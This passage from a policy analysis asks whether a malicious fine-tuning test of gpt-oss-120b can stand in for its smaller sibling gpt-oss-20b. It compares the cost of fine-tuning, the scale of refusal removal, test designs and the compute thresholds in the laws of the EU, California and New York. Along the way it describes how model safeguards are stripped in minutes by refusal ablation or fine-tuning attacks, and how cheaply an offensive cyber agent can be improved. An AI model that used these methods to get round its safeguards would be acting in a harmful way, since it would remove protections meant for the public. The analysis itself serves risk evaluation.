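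How well this carries over to biology depends on whether the knowledge exists in writing. Cybersecurity has large public catalogues of vulnerabilities, weaknesses and attack methods, and Ovadia and colleagues drew heavily on them. In biology, gpt-oss-120b fell furthest short of the experts on troubleshooting, much of which scientists learn at the bench and never publish. No model, small or large, can learn that unpublished part from text. Further pre-training in biology, which OpenAI did not try, could still raise both models above gpt-oss-120b's measured score.

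### Size across generations

The reasons to expect a larger model to stay more capable than a smaller one all assume that the same developer trained both models at about the same time and by similar methods. Size is a poor guide to capability across generations. For example, Google's smallest Gemma 4 model roughly matches a predecessor more than ten times its size.

In the privilege-escalation scenarios, too, a newer small model did better than an older, larger one. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, solved 17 percent of them in Probst and colleagues' basic set-up, with three attempts at each. The July 2025 version of Qwen3 4B succeeded in 41 percent of single runs before Normann and colleagues had trained it. The two teams used different software, which could explain some of the difference. But in Normann and colleagues' own tests, the 4B model also beat the original Qwen3 8B, from a few months earlier,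 which succeeded in 31 percent of runs.

OpenAI's result for gpt-oss-120b can therefore serve as an upper bound for its smaller sibling, gpt-oss-20b, but not for small models in general. At the end of 2026, someone looking for a small model to specialise would have little reason to choose gpt-oss-20b when newer models of its size are available.

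## Does cheaper fine-tuning put the capability in more hands?

A smaller model that never becomes more capable than the largest one could still do more harm if many more people can afford to fine-tune and run it. Whether this applies to gpt-oss-20b depends on which resources it needs less of. Compared with gpt-oss-120b, it mainly needs less memory. The difference in computation is much smaller, and an attacker needs the same data and skill for either model.

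### What the smaller model saves

Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), and the whole model has to fit in their memory. OpenAI compressed most of the gpt-oss weights to about 4.25 bits each, which reduced the files to 60.8 GiB for gpt-oss-120b and 12.8 GiB for gpt-oss-20b. (A GiB is about 7 percent more than a gigabyte.) The larger model fits on a single data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. The smaller one runs in 16 GB, which many laptops have.

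Training takes far more memory than running. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and for each one the computer has to keep the weight itself, the latest correction to it, and running averages of earlier corrections, some of them at high precision. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter:

gpt-oss-120b: 116.8 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 1.87 TB

gpt-oss-20b: 20.9 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 335 GB

That requires 24 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each for the flagship and 5 for the small variant. Both actually need more, because training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of each calculation. Reinforcement learning needs still more, because the model must generate its own attempts.

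The models differ much less in computation than in memory, because the flagship has only about 1.4 times as many active parameters as the smaller model. The inactive experts must still be kept in memory, since the next token might need any of them.

Low-rank adapters shrink the memory gap because training stores gradients and running averages only for the small set of added parameters. The table assumes an adapter with 100 million parameters, which takes 1.6 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. All the training figures exclude the memory used by activations.

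| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.87 TB, or 24 GPUs | 335 GB, or 5 GPUs |
| Adapter, original weights expanded to 16 bits | 235 GB, or 3 GPUs | 43 GB, or 1 GPU |
| Adapter, original weights left compressed | 67 GB, or 1 GPU | 15 GB, or 1 smaller GPU |
| Parameters used per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |

The flagship still needs four to six times as much memory in every case. But the extra equipment it needs falls from 19 data-centre GPUs to two, and then to a data-centre GPU instead of a good gaming card.

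Renting GPUs narrows the gap further. Cloud companies charge for each GPU by the hour, so 24 GPUs for one hour cost the same as 5 GPUs for just under five. In 2025 an 80 GB GPU cost about $4.50 an hour on Amazon's cloud. Suppose a training run on gpt-oss-20b takes 50 GPU-hours, or 10 hours on 5 GPUs. It would cost $225. The same run on gpt-oss-120b would need about 1.4 times as much computation, or 71 GPU-hours. On 24 GPUs that would take about three hours and cost about $320.

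The real difference would be larger than $95, because GPUs that share one model lose time exchanging data and some of the flagship's 128 experts will sit idle while others are busy. But an attacker who rents GPUs doesn't pay 5.6 times as much just because the flagship takes up 5.6 times as much memory.

The saving is most useful to someone who can't or won't rent cloud hardware. A person with a suitable gaming computer can train an adapter for gpt-oss-20b at home for the price of the electricity, without giving a cloud company their name and payment card. The same computer can't train an adapter for gpt-oss-120b.

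Preparation can cost more than the computing. Someone who trains a model in biology needs the same expert questions and working knowledge of the subject whichever size they choose. If preparation costs a hypothetical $20,000 and the computing costs $2,250 for the small variant and $3,200 for the flagship, the flagship costs only about 4 percent more overall. Even if the flagship's computing cost 5.6 times as much as the small variant's, its total would be less than 50 percent higher.

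Money is also only one of the six attributes Zhang uses to describe attackers. A smaller model makes the financial and technical requirements easier to meet, but it does little to help someone who lacks knowledge of the field, an organisation or time.

### How far a small budget goes

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured what an attacker could achieve with 8 GPU-hours, which cost less than $36. They started with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model and connected it to software that let it run commands. The attacker had no outside data or help from a stronger model, and could learn only from whether each attempt succeeded.

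The model attempted 36 capture-the-flag challenges from a competition for high school students and solved 58 percent with one attempt at each. Within the budget, the best method raised this rate by more than 40 percent relative to the baseline, which puts it above 81 percent.

That method involved no training. After each failure, the model wrote itself new advice and tried again, up to 15 times. The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the baseline allows only one attempt. But simple repetition did worse than the method, even though the budget allowed up to 33 attempts.

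Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful solutions to other challenges, which consistently improved its results on the test challenges. The whole process took 7.1 GPU-hours, including 4.3 for the training itself, and cost about $32 at the same prices. By the 16-byte rule, full fine-tuning of a model this size needs about 512 GB of memory, far more than any home computer has. The researchers spread the training over 16 GPUs, which would have finished it in about 16 minutes if all of them worked throughout. So an attacker with a small budget could still fine-tune a model that needs a large machine, provided they need the machine only briefly.

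Longer training had a cost. It made the model's attempts more alike, so trying repeatedly helped less.

The gains that take the least computing power also depend on the attacker being able to start again after a failed attempt. Wei and colleagues point out that if the target keeps a record of failed attempts, the attacker has to improve the model beforehand on practice material, which takes more computing power and preparation.

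This is good evidence that people with little money can improve a cyber agent, but we can learn little from it about whether a smaller model would let more of them do so. Wei and colleagues tested only one model size, so they can't show how the gains per dollar change with size. Most of the improvement came from running the model, and the larger gpt-oss model needs only about 1.4 times as much computation to run as the smaller one. The high school challenges are also far easier than the attacks described in OpenAI's High threshold.

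Removing refusals costs even less. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, a US research organisation, describes a 2026 study in which Guerra's team tampered with several open-weight models. The team found that the models were nearly as capable as the best closed ones and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", within reach of many capable actors. Guerra gives no price, but Casper and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even on a model whose safeguards withstand thousands of training steps.

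In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), Financial Times reporters describe using a free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, without specialist hardware. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, more than three times as many as gpt-oss-20b. If removing safeguards is this easy on a large model, using a smaller one can't make it much more accessible.

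Some models need hardly any tampering to answer dangerous biology prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models, open and closed, and reports that their behaviour on such prompts differed by more than 90 percentage points, so the least cautious model must have refused fewer than one in ten.

Domain training still takes skill, but it may be getting easier for both large and small models. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that a capable AI agent can do the engineering for an attacker, which leaves cost as the main obstacle. Even with an agent writing the training code, an attacker who knows no biology would struggle to tell whether the resulting model gives good advice.

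### What the download counts show

Download figures give a rough idea of how many people can use each model. With millions of downloads a month, gpt-oss-120b is clearly in wide use despite its size. The number of users is certainly lower than the number of downloads, because companies' automated systems often download the same model repeatedly. A higher count for gpt-oss-20b would show that it is more popular, but not that its extra users were unable to run gpt-oss-120b, since many people pick a small model because it is faster.

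Counts of modified models are more relevant. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* puts the number of gpt-oss versions without safeguards in the hundreds. They are part of a much larger group of modified models. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models (the popular name for models with refusal ablation) in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News later found more than 8,000 under the same search term.

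These are counts of files, many of which are near-copies in different formats, and one person can publish dozens. They show that modifying models has become common, but they don't measure how many people have tried it, let alone how many intend harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and treats highly motivated malicious actors as the main concern. Motivated attackers are also the most likely to pay for a rented GPU.

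### When someone else has done the training

Most people who use a modified model have not modified it themselves. The developer of the tool that the Financial Times tested told the paper that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 models without safeguards, and that others had downloaded those models 13 million times. That averages about 3,700 downloads per model, so even if most downloads were automated, users must greatly outnumber makers.

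Sharing fine-tuned models weakens the part of the access claim that rests on training costs. If one skilled person fine-tunes gpt-oss-120b for a hypothetical $3,200 and 1,000 people download the result, the training costs $3.20 per user. The saving from choosing gpt-oss-20b instead falls from $950 for someone working alone to $0.95 per user. Adapters are also easy to share, since one with 100 million parameters takes up about 200 MB and anyone who already has the original model can add it.

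The cost of running the model then matters more. gpt-oss-120b can run on an 80 GB GPU, which costs $450 for 100 hours at the prices above, or more slowly on a desktop computer with enough ordinary memory. gpt-oss-20b runs on a computer that many people already own. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told WXXI News that anyone with internet access and "a laptop for like 400 bucks" can now run a model without safeguards. That may be true of a model the size of gpt-oss-20b, but not of gpt-oss-120b.

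It is less clear who would publish a dangerous model. People who remove a model's refusals often do so openly, because they object to the restrictions or want a model that answers more questions. A criminal group that has trained a model to break into networks, or anyone planning a biological attack, has good reason to keep their model private. Refusal removal, which is cheap and general, is therefore the modification most likely to circulate.

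Specialised capability can also spread without malicious intent. METR gives a biology start-up as an example of an actor outside OpenAI's threat model. The start-up would pay for the expert data and the computing, and once it published its retrained weights, an attacker would only have to remove the refusals.

METR's example is a problem for OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b as well as for its lack of a test of gpt-oss-20b. A well-funded start-up has little reason to choose the smaller model to save on training, and it could retrain gpt-oss-120b to be more capable than the version OpenAI tested. It might still choose gpt-oss-20b because its customers want a model that runs on their own computers. The smaller model would then reach more people because it is cheap to run, even though the start-up could easily have afforded to train the larger one.

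### Which model an attacker would choose

An attacker can use open models other than the two gpt-oss models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares the Beam model with 12 open models on questions about biological weapons. The 12 include gpt-oss-120b and much newer models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but not gpt-oss-20b.

An attacker with more money could use a larger model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. The news site Forkast describes a test on a simulated corporate network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for leading US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did not complete an attack on any of five simpler networks without help. The networks differ,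 but the gap is wide enough to suggest that an attacker who could afford Kimi K3 would prefer it.

However, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 TB. Eighteen 80 GB GPUs would hold them with little memory left to process a request. At $4.50 per GPU-hour, running the model on them costs $81 an hour, or $8,100 for 100 hours, compared with $450 for gpt-oss-120b. Full fine-tuning would need several times as much memory. An attacker could avoid these costs by paying a company that hosts the model, but the company could watch for misuse.

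Someone limited to a home computer can choose among many small models, some of them newer and more capable than gpt-oss-20b. Whether gpt-oss-20b put the capability in more hands therefore depends on how much it added to the small models people already had in August 2025. OpenAI's comparison of the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b with three large Chinese models is little evidence of this, because an attacker who can run only a small model gains nothing from Kimi K2 or DeepSeek R1 being as capable as gpt-oss-120b.

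A proper estimate of marginal risk for gpt-oss-20b would compare it with other models that fit in about 16 GB of memory. OpenAI published no such comparison, and the resulting estimate might have been higher than the one for gpt-oss-120b.

### Materials and laboratory skill

In biology, a cheaper model only slightly reduces the total cost of an attack. An attacker who has obtained useful information must still acquire materials, make and test the agent, and find a way to release it. Guerra describes technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout this process.

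Different attackers face different barriers. In August, RAND (2026) announced a defence strategy that lists nine kinds of safeguard, including wider screening of customers who order biological materials. Guerra and colleagues think that cutting off access to key materials and information may stop a lone attacker with few resources. Well-funded groups and state programmes are harder to stop this way, and for them Guerra and colleagues put more weight on deterrence through early detection and on tracing attacks to their source.

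Neither state programmes nor lone individuals gain much from cheaper fine-tuning. A state programme can afford to fine-tune any open model. A lone individual may be able to afford only a small one, but would also lack a laboratory. Anyone who can pay for equipment and materials can almost certainly find a few hundred dollars to rent a GPU. The small variant adds capable attackers only if some people have laboratory access and skill but can't get access to a larger computer, and there are probably few of them.

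In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that the need for hands-on skill does not put biological weapons out of reach of people who rely on AI. They argue that what looks like unteachable skill consists of separate abilities, many of which a model can explain in words. If they are right, AI could considerably increase the number of capable attackers. Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that AI in biology is advancing very fast, but that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed.

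Brent and McKelvey's argument supports the claim about access only if the small model can give that kind of guidance. This is doubtful because gpt-oss-20b has weaker specialist knowledge and gives false answers more often than the larger model.

Cyberattacks need no laboratory, and the attacker may already own everything else required. The model's price is therefore a larger share of the total cost, and a cheap model is more likely to bring in new attackers. But many cybercriminals expect to make a profit, and $450 is a small investment for them. The price matters most to people with little money and no prospect of earning it back, such as teenagers experimenting at home.

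### How many attackers, and how likely each is to succeed

The table below applies the formula for expected extra incidents to releasing each model size alone and both together. OpenAI has published no estimate of the number of attackers or their added chance of success for gpt-oss-20b, so every number is invented. In this example, the flagship helps each attacker twice as much as the small variant does, and everyone who can use the flagship can also use the small variant.

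| Invented situation | Extra incidents, flagship alone | Extra incidents, small variant alone | Extra incidents, both released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on small organisations, with each attacker doing the fine-tuning | 200 people × 2% = 4 | 600 people × 1% = 6 | 4 + (400 × 1%) = 8 |
| The same attacks, after someone publishes fine-tuned versions of both | 1,500 people × 2% = 30 | 2,000 people × 1% = 20 | 30 + (500 × 1%) = 35 |
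| Biological attacks | 10 people × 0.2% = 0.02 | 10 people × 0.1% = 0.01 | 0.02 + (0 × 0.1%) = 0.02 |

When all the attackers train their own models, the small variant does more harm than the flagship because three times as many people can use it, although it is half as helpful to each. Once someone publishes fine-tuned versions, the flagship does more harm because many people who couldn't have trained it can afford to run it. In biology, the small variant adds no further harm because the same ten people have the necessary laboratory access whichever model they use.

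The last column applies to a developer that releases both sizes, as OpenAI did. People who can use the flagship will generally prefer it, so the small variant adds harm only through people who can't use the flagship. In the invented cyber examples, there are 400 such people before anyone shares a fine-tuned model, and the small variant accounts for half of the extra incidents. After someone shares one, the group grows to 500, but the small variant's share falls to one seventh. An 80 GB GPU rents for a few dollars an hour, so the real group would be mostly people who are unwilling to rent one or don't know how.

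## Ways to test a whole family, and what current rules require

Estimating how many people would misuse gpt-oss-20b is hard, but an evaluator could measure what the model can do after malicious fine-tuning (MFT). There are at least four ways to extend this test to a whole family. Some better show whether a small variant can outperform the largest model, and others better show what attackers with little money could do.

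### Four designs

| Design | What it assumes | Extra work for gpt-oss | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MFT of every size | Staff can elicit every size equally well | Two more full training runs, one per field | What attackers with small budgets can do |
| The same attacker budget on each size | Money is what limits attackers | Several runs, most of them small | Gains that cost more than the largest budget |
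| A cheap screen of the small variant, then full MFT if it comes near the flagship | Early results predict later ones | One short run per field | A model that starts badly but gains a lot from long training |
| Extrapolation from several sizes | Scores change smoothly with size | Two sizes are too few | A size that departs from the trend |

The most direct way to test whether a small variant can exceed the flagship's measured score is to run full MFT on every size. This works only if the evaluator adjusts the training for each size instead of reusing the flagship's settings.

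Spending the same amount on each model size shows which one would work best for a given attacker, provided the budget covers all of the attacker's expenses. A run that uses $30,000 of computing and OpenAI's expert-written biology material does not represent an attacker with $30,000. The low-budget runs should use only tools and data that such an attacker could get. Wei and colleagues did this for one model size.

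A quick screen should include a short round of domain training as well as anti-refusal training. In Normann and colleagues' experiment, the untrained small model trailed Gemma 4 31B by 40 percentage points. An evaluator who only removed refusals would have seen that gap and stopped. The first stage of training closed nearly all of it, which would have justified a full test.

OpenAI already works in a similar order when it assesses a single model. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with AI laws, models first go through scalable tests that approximate dangerous capabilities. OpenAI then also considers slower and more expensive evidence, such as testing by outside experts.

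Extrapolation needs at least three sizes, because a straight line fits any two points and the evaluator can't tell whether the trend is real. It would suit a family such as Gemma 4, which has five sizes, although one is a mixture-of-experts model and may not follow the same trend. Extrapolation can also reveal that the largest model was poorly elicited. Using FAR.AI's Safety Gap Toolkit, researchers measured scores of 0.73 for Llama 8B and 0.81 for Llama 70B after refusal ablation. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of size, Llama 405B should reach about 0.87, but the researchers measured only 0.68.

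### A grid for gpt-oss

One possible test of the gpt-oss family would combine two sizes, two fields and three attacker budgets, which makes 12 results:

| | $1,000 | $30,000 | $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, biology | Missing | Missing | OpenAI's 2025 test |
| gpt-oss-120b, cybersecurity | Missing | Missing | OpenAI's 2025 test |
| gpt-oss-20b, biology | Missing | Missing | Missing |
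| gpt-oss-20b, cybersecurity | Missing | Missing | Missing |

OpenAI's test only roughly fits the last column, because the company assumed a seven-figure budget but did not publish what it spent. Of the ten missing results, the eight cheaper ones would cost $124,000 together and the other two $2 million, not counting staff time and testing. Starting with the cheaper ones would make sense, and they would also serve as a screen.

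The results would bear on the inherited clearance (the conclusion that gpt-oss-20b is below High because gpt-oss-120b is) as follows:

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| In both fields, gpt-oss-20b stays clearly below the flagship's $1 million score at every budget | The inherited clearance holds for budgets up to $1 million |
| gpt-oss-20b beats the flagship at $1,000 or $30,000, but never beats its $1 million score | The clearance still holds, but the small variant is the better choice for attackers with little money |
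| gpt-oss-20b beats the flagship's $1 million score but stays below High | The inference from the flagship fails, and the case for release now rests on the small variant's own test |
| gpt-oss-20b reaches High in either field | The clearance was wrong |
| gpt-oss-120b does better on $30,000 than on $1 million | The original test did not fully elicit the flagship, so its score is not a reliable limit for either model |

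The evaluator should compare the models on each important test as well as on average, because the small variant could outperform the flagship on a decisive skill, such as correcting laboratory procedures, even if it does worse on others.

Small differences in score would prove little. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so a score of about 40 percent has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. If the evaluator treats the two models' results as independent, one model has to lead by about 13 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Comparing their answers question by question would reduce that figure. The small variant also has six results, any of which could be high by chance, so the evaluator should repeat any test that gives a surprising result.

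The grid would show developers of later model families how far they can trust a test of the largest model alone, though it comes too late to affect the gpt-oss release.

### Choosing a baseline for marginal risk

Even a small variant that stays below High could add to the risk from models people already have. How much it adds depends on which models the evaluator compares it with. Suppose gpt-oss-20b scores 40 on an invented scale after MFT. The best existing open-weight model of any size scores 55, and the best one that runs in 16 GB of memory scores 32. Then gpt-oss-20b adds 8 points over the best model that runs in 16 GB, but nothing over the best model of any size.

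Each answer is right for a different group of attackers. Someone who can rent a large GPU could already reach 55 and gains nothing from the new model. Someone who has only a home computer, or who won't use a cloud company for fear of leaving a trail, goes from 32 to 40. An evaluator could report both figures and estimate how many people are in each group.

When a developer releases a whole family at once, comparing the smaller models with models of any size will never show that they add risk, as long as the flagship is more capable. Comparing them only with models that run on the same hardware can make a release look important even if hardly any capable attacker is limited to a home computer. For either comparison to be fair, the evaluator also has to fine-tune the existing models.

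Legislators and regulators have chosen different baselines. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a commitment to protect models against theft, but exempts any model less capable than at least one that people can already download, regardless of size or hardware. California's legal definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can get from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as gpt-oss). A developer there therefore can't discount the information its model gives just because another open-weight model gives it too.

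### Compute thresholds

Whether the laws of California, New York and the EU cover a model depends largely on how many calculations were used to train it. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. Converting this to a number of calculations requires assuming that an H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations per second at 16-bit precision and that the training used 40 percent of that speed on average.

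2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

OpenAI used almost ten times fewer hours for gpt-oss-20b, so its total is slightly more than a tenth of this.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated training compute | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Share of the EU threshold, 10^25 | 30% | 3% |
| Share of the California and New York threshold, 10^26 | 3% | 0.3% |

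Both models are probably below all three thresholds. Even if the GPUs had run at full speed throughout, gpt-oss-120b would have used only 7.6 × 10^24 operations. The true figure may well be lower than the estimate of 3 × 10^24. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, so that estimate would mean about 98 trillion tokens, whereas OpenAI mentions only "trillions".

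The total training compute could also be higher, because OpenAI gives the GPU-hours in its account of pre-training and they may not include post-training. But gpt-oss-120b would reach the EU threshold only if post-training used more than twice as much compute as pre-training.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved the month after the gpt-oss release, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a developer makes a small variant by cutting down and retraining a frontier model, the original model's computing arguably counts towards the variant's total. If it trains a model of the same size from scratch, only that model's own training seems to count, even if a frontier model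 wrote the training material. The definitions contain no separate rule for distilled models.

The bill requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The companies choose their own methods, and the reporting rules do not require them to fine-tune the model first. The legislature acknowledged that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

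New York's original RAISE Act went further, according to a client alert on the legal news site JD Supra. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing, as well as any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The legislature then replaced the definitions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same compute threshold as California's law and no clause on distillation. The governor signed the change on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

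The distillation clause might still not have covered the smallest models. At the $4.50 per GPU-hour used earlier, training gpt-oss-120b cost about $9.5 million and training gpt-oss-20b about $1 million. If OpenAI had spent those amounts distilling both from a model above the threshold, the original Act would have covered gpt-oss-120b but not gpt-oss-20b.

EU regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings additional duties. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter think this threshold may soon cover too many models. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. They suggest that the European Commission raise the threshold or consider a model's capabilities as well as the computing used to train it.

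The flagship of a model family usually reaches a compute threshold first. If a developer uses ten times as much compute to train its flagship as its small variant, as OpenAI roughly did, the small variant will reach 10^25 operations only when the flagship reaches 10^26. Until then, the law may require an assessment of only the flagship.

### Similarly safe models in the EU code

The most detailed rules on when a developer may rely on an earlier assessment of another model are in the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI as a signatory. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so it probably does not cover either gpt-oss model, but it could cover families of larger models.

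The full text is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer may treat one of its models as a "safe reference model" if it has fully assessed the model's risks, found them acceptable and reported this to the EU's AI Office. (Models already on the market when the chapter came out can qualify without this step.) The developer must also know the model well and have no other reason to doubt its safety. It may then treat another model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk under three conditions:

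1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

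The developer has to allow a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together, demonstrates that Opus is safe, and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

If a model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to arrange independent outside evaluations of it, give outside evaluators free access after release, or update its report every six months. The developer must still run its own evaluations, so under the Code it can test a small variant less but can't skip testing it.

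OpenAI's published results would not show that gpt-oss-20b met these conditions, because they don't include its performance on dangerous biology or cybersecurity tasks. One could also argue that a small variant fails the conditions because more attackers can use it. The Code lists the number, capacity and motivation of potential attackers among the sources of risk, and misuse by people with only a home computer could count as a materially different way of causing harm.

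The Code is less clear about whether the developer has to compare the models after fine-tuning. It requires elicitation that at least matches what the relevant attackers could do, and gives fine-tuning as an example of a suitable method. The benchmarks for comparing two models come under the same evaluation rules, which suggests a developer should fine-tune both when attackers could. But the word "light-weight" suggests a quicker comparison. A developer that compared only the released versions could miss a small variant that gains an unusual amount from fine-tuning.

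Developers also have to allow for incomplete elicitation (e in the earlier formula M + e + s < T) when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. A developer that relies on a reference model has to explain to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions.

If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessment it had been allowed to reduce. That may work for a closed model, which the developer can restrict in the meantime, but not for an open-weight model.

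### OpenAI's own policy

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can apply to models that the laws leave out, because it does not depend on legal compute thresholds. In it, OpenAI commits to evaluating the capabilities of "in-scope" models before deploying them. The framework's rule for derived models, described earlier, does not seem to cover gpt-oss-20b.

OpenAI chose the fields for its MFT test by asking where fine-tuning could plausibly bring gpt-oss-120b to High capability. It could have asked the same about gpt-oss-20b, but it doesn't answer that question in the model card. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. The case for ruling out High capability for gpt-oss-20b rests on the result for gpt-oss-120b.

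OpenAI is rewriting its safety framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). It could use the rewrite to specify when testing one model is enough to clear another, and whether staff must first compare the two after fine-tuning.
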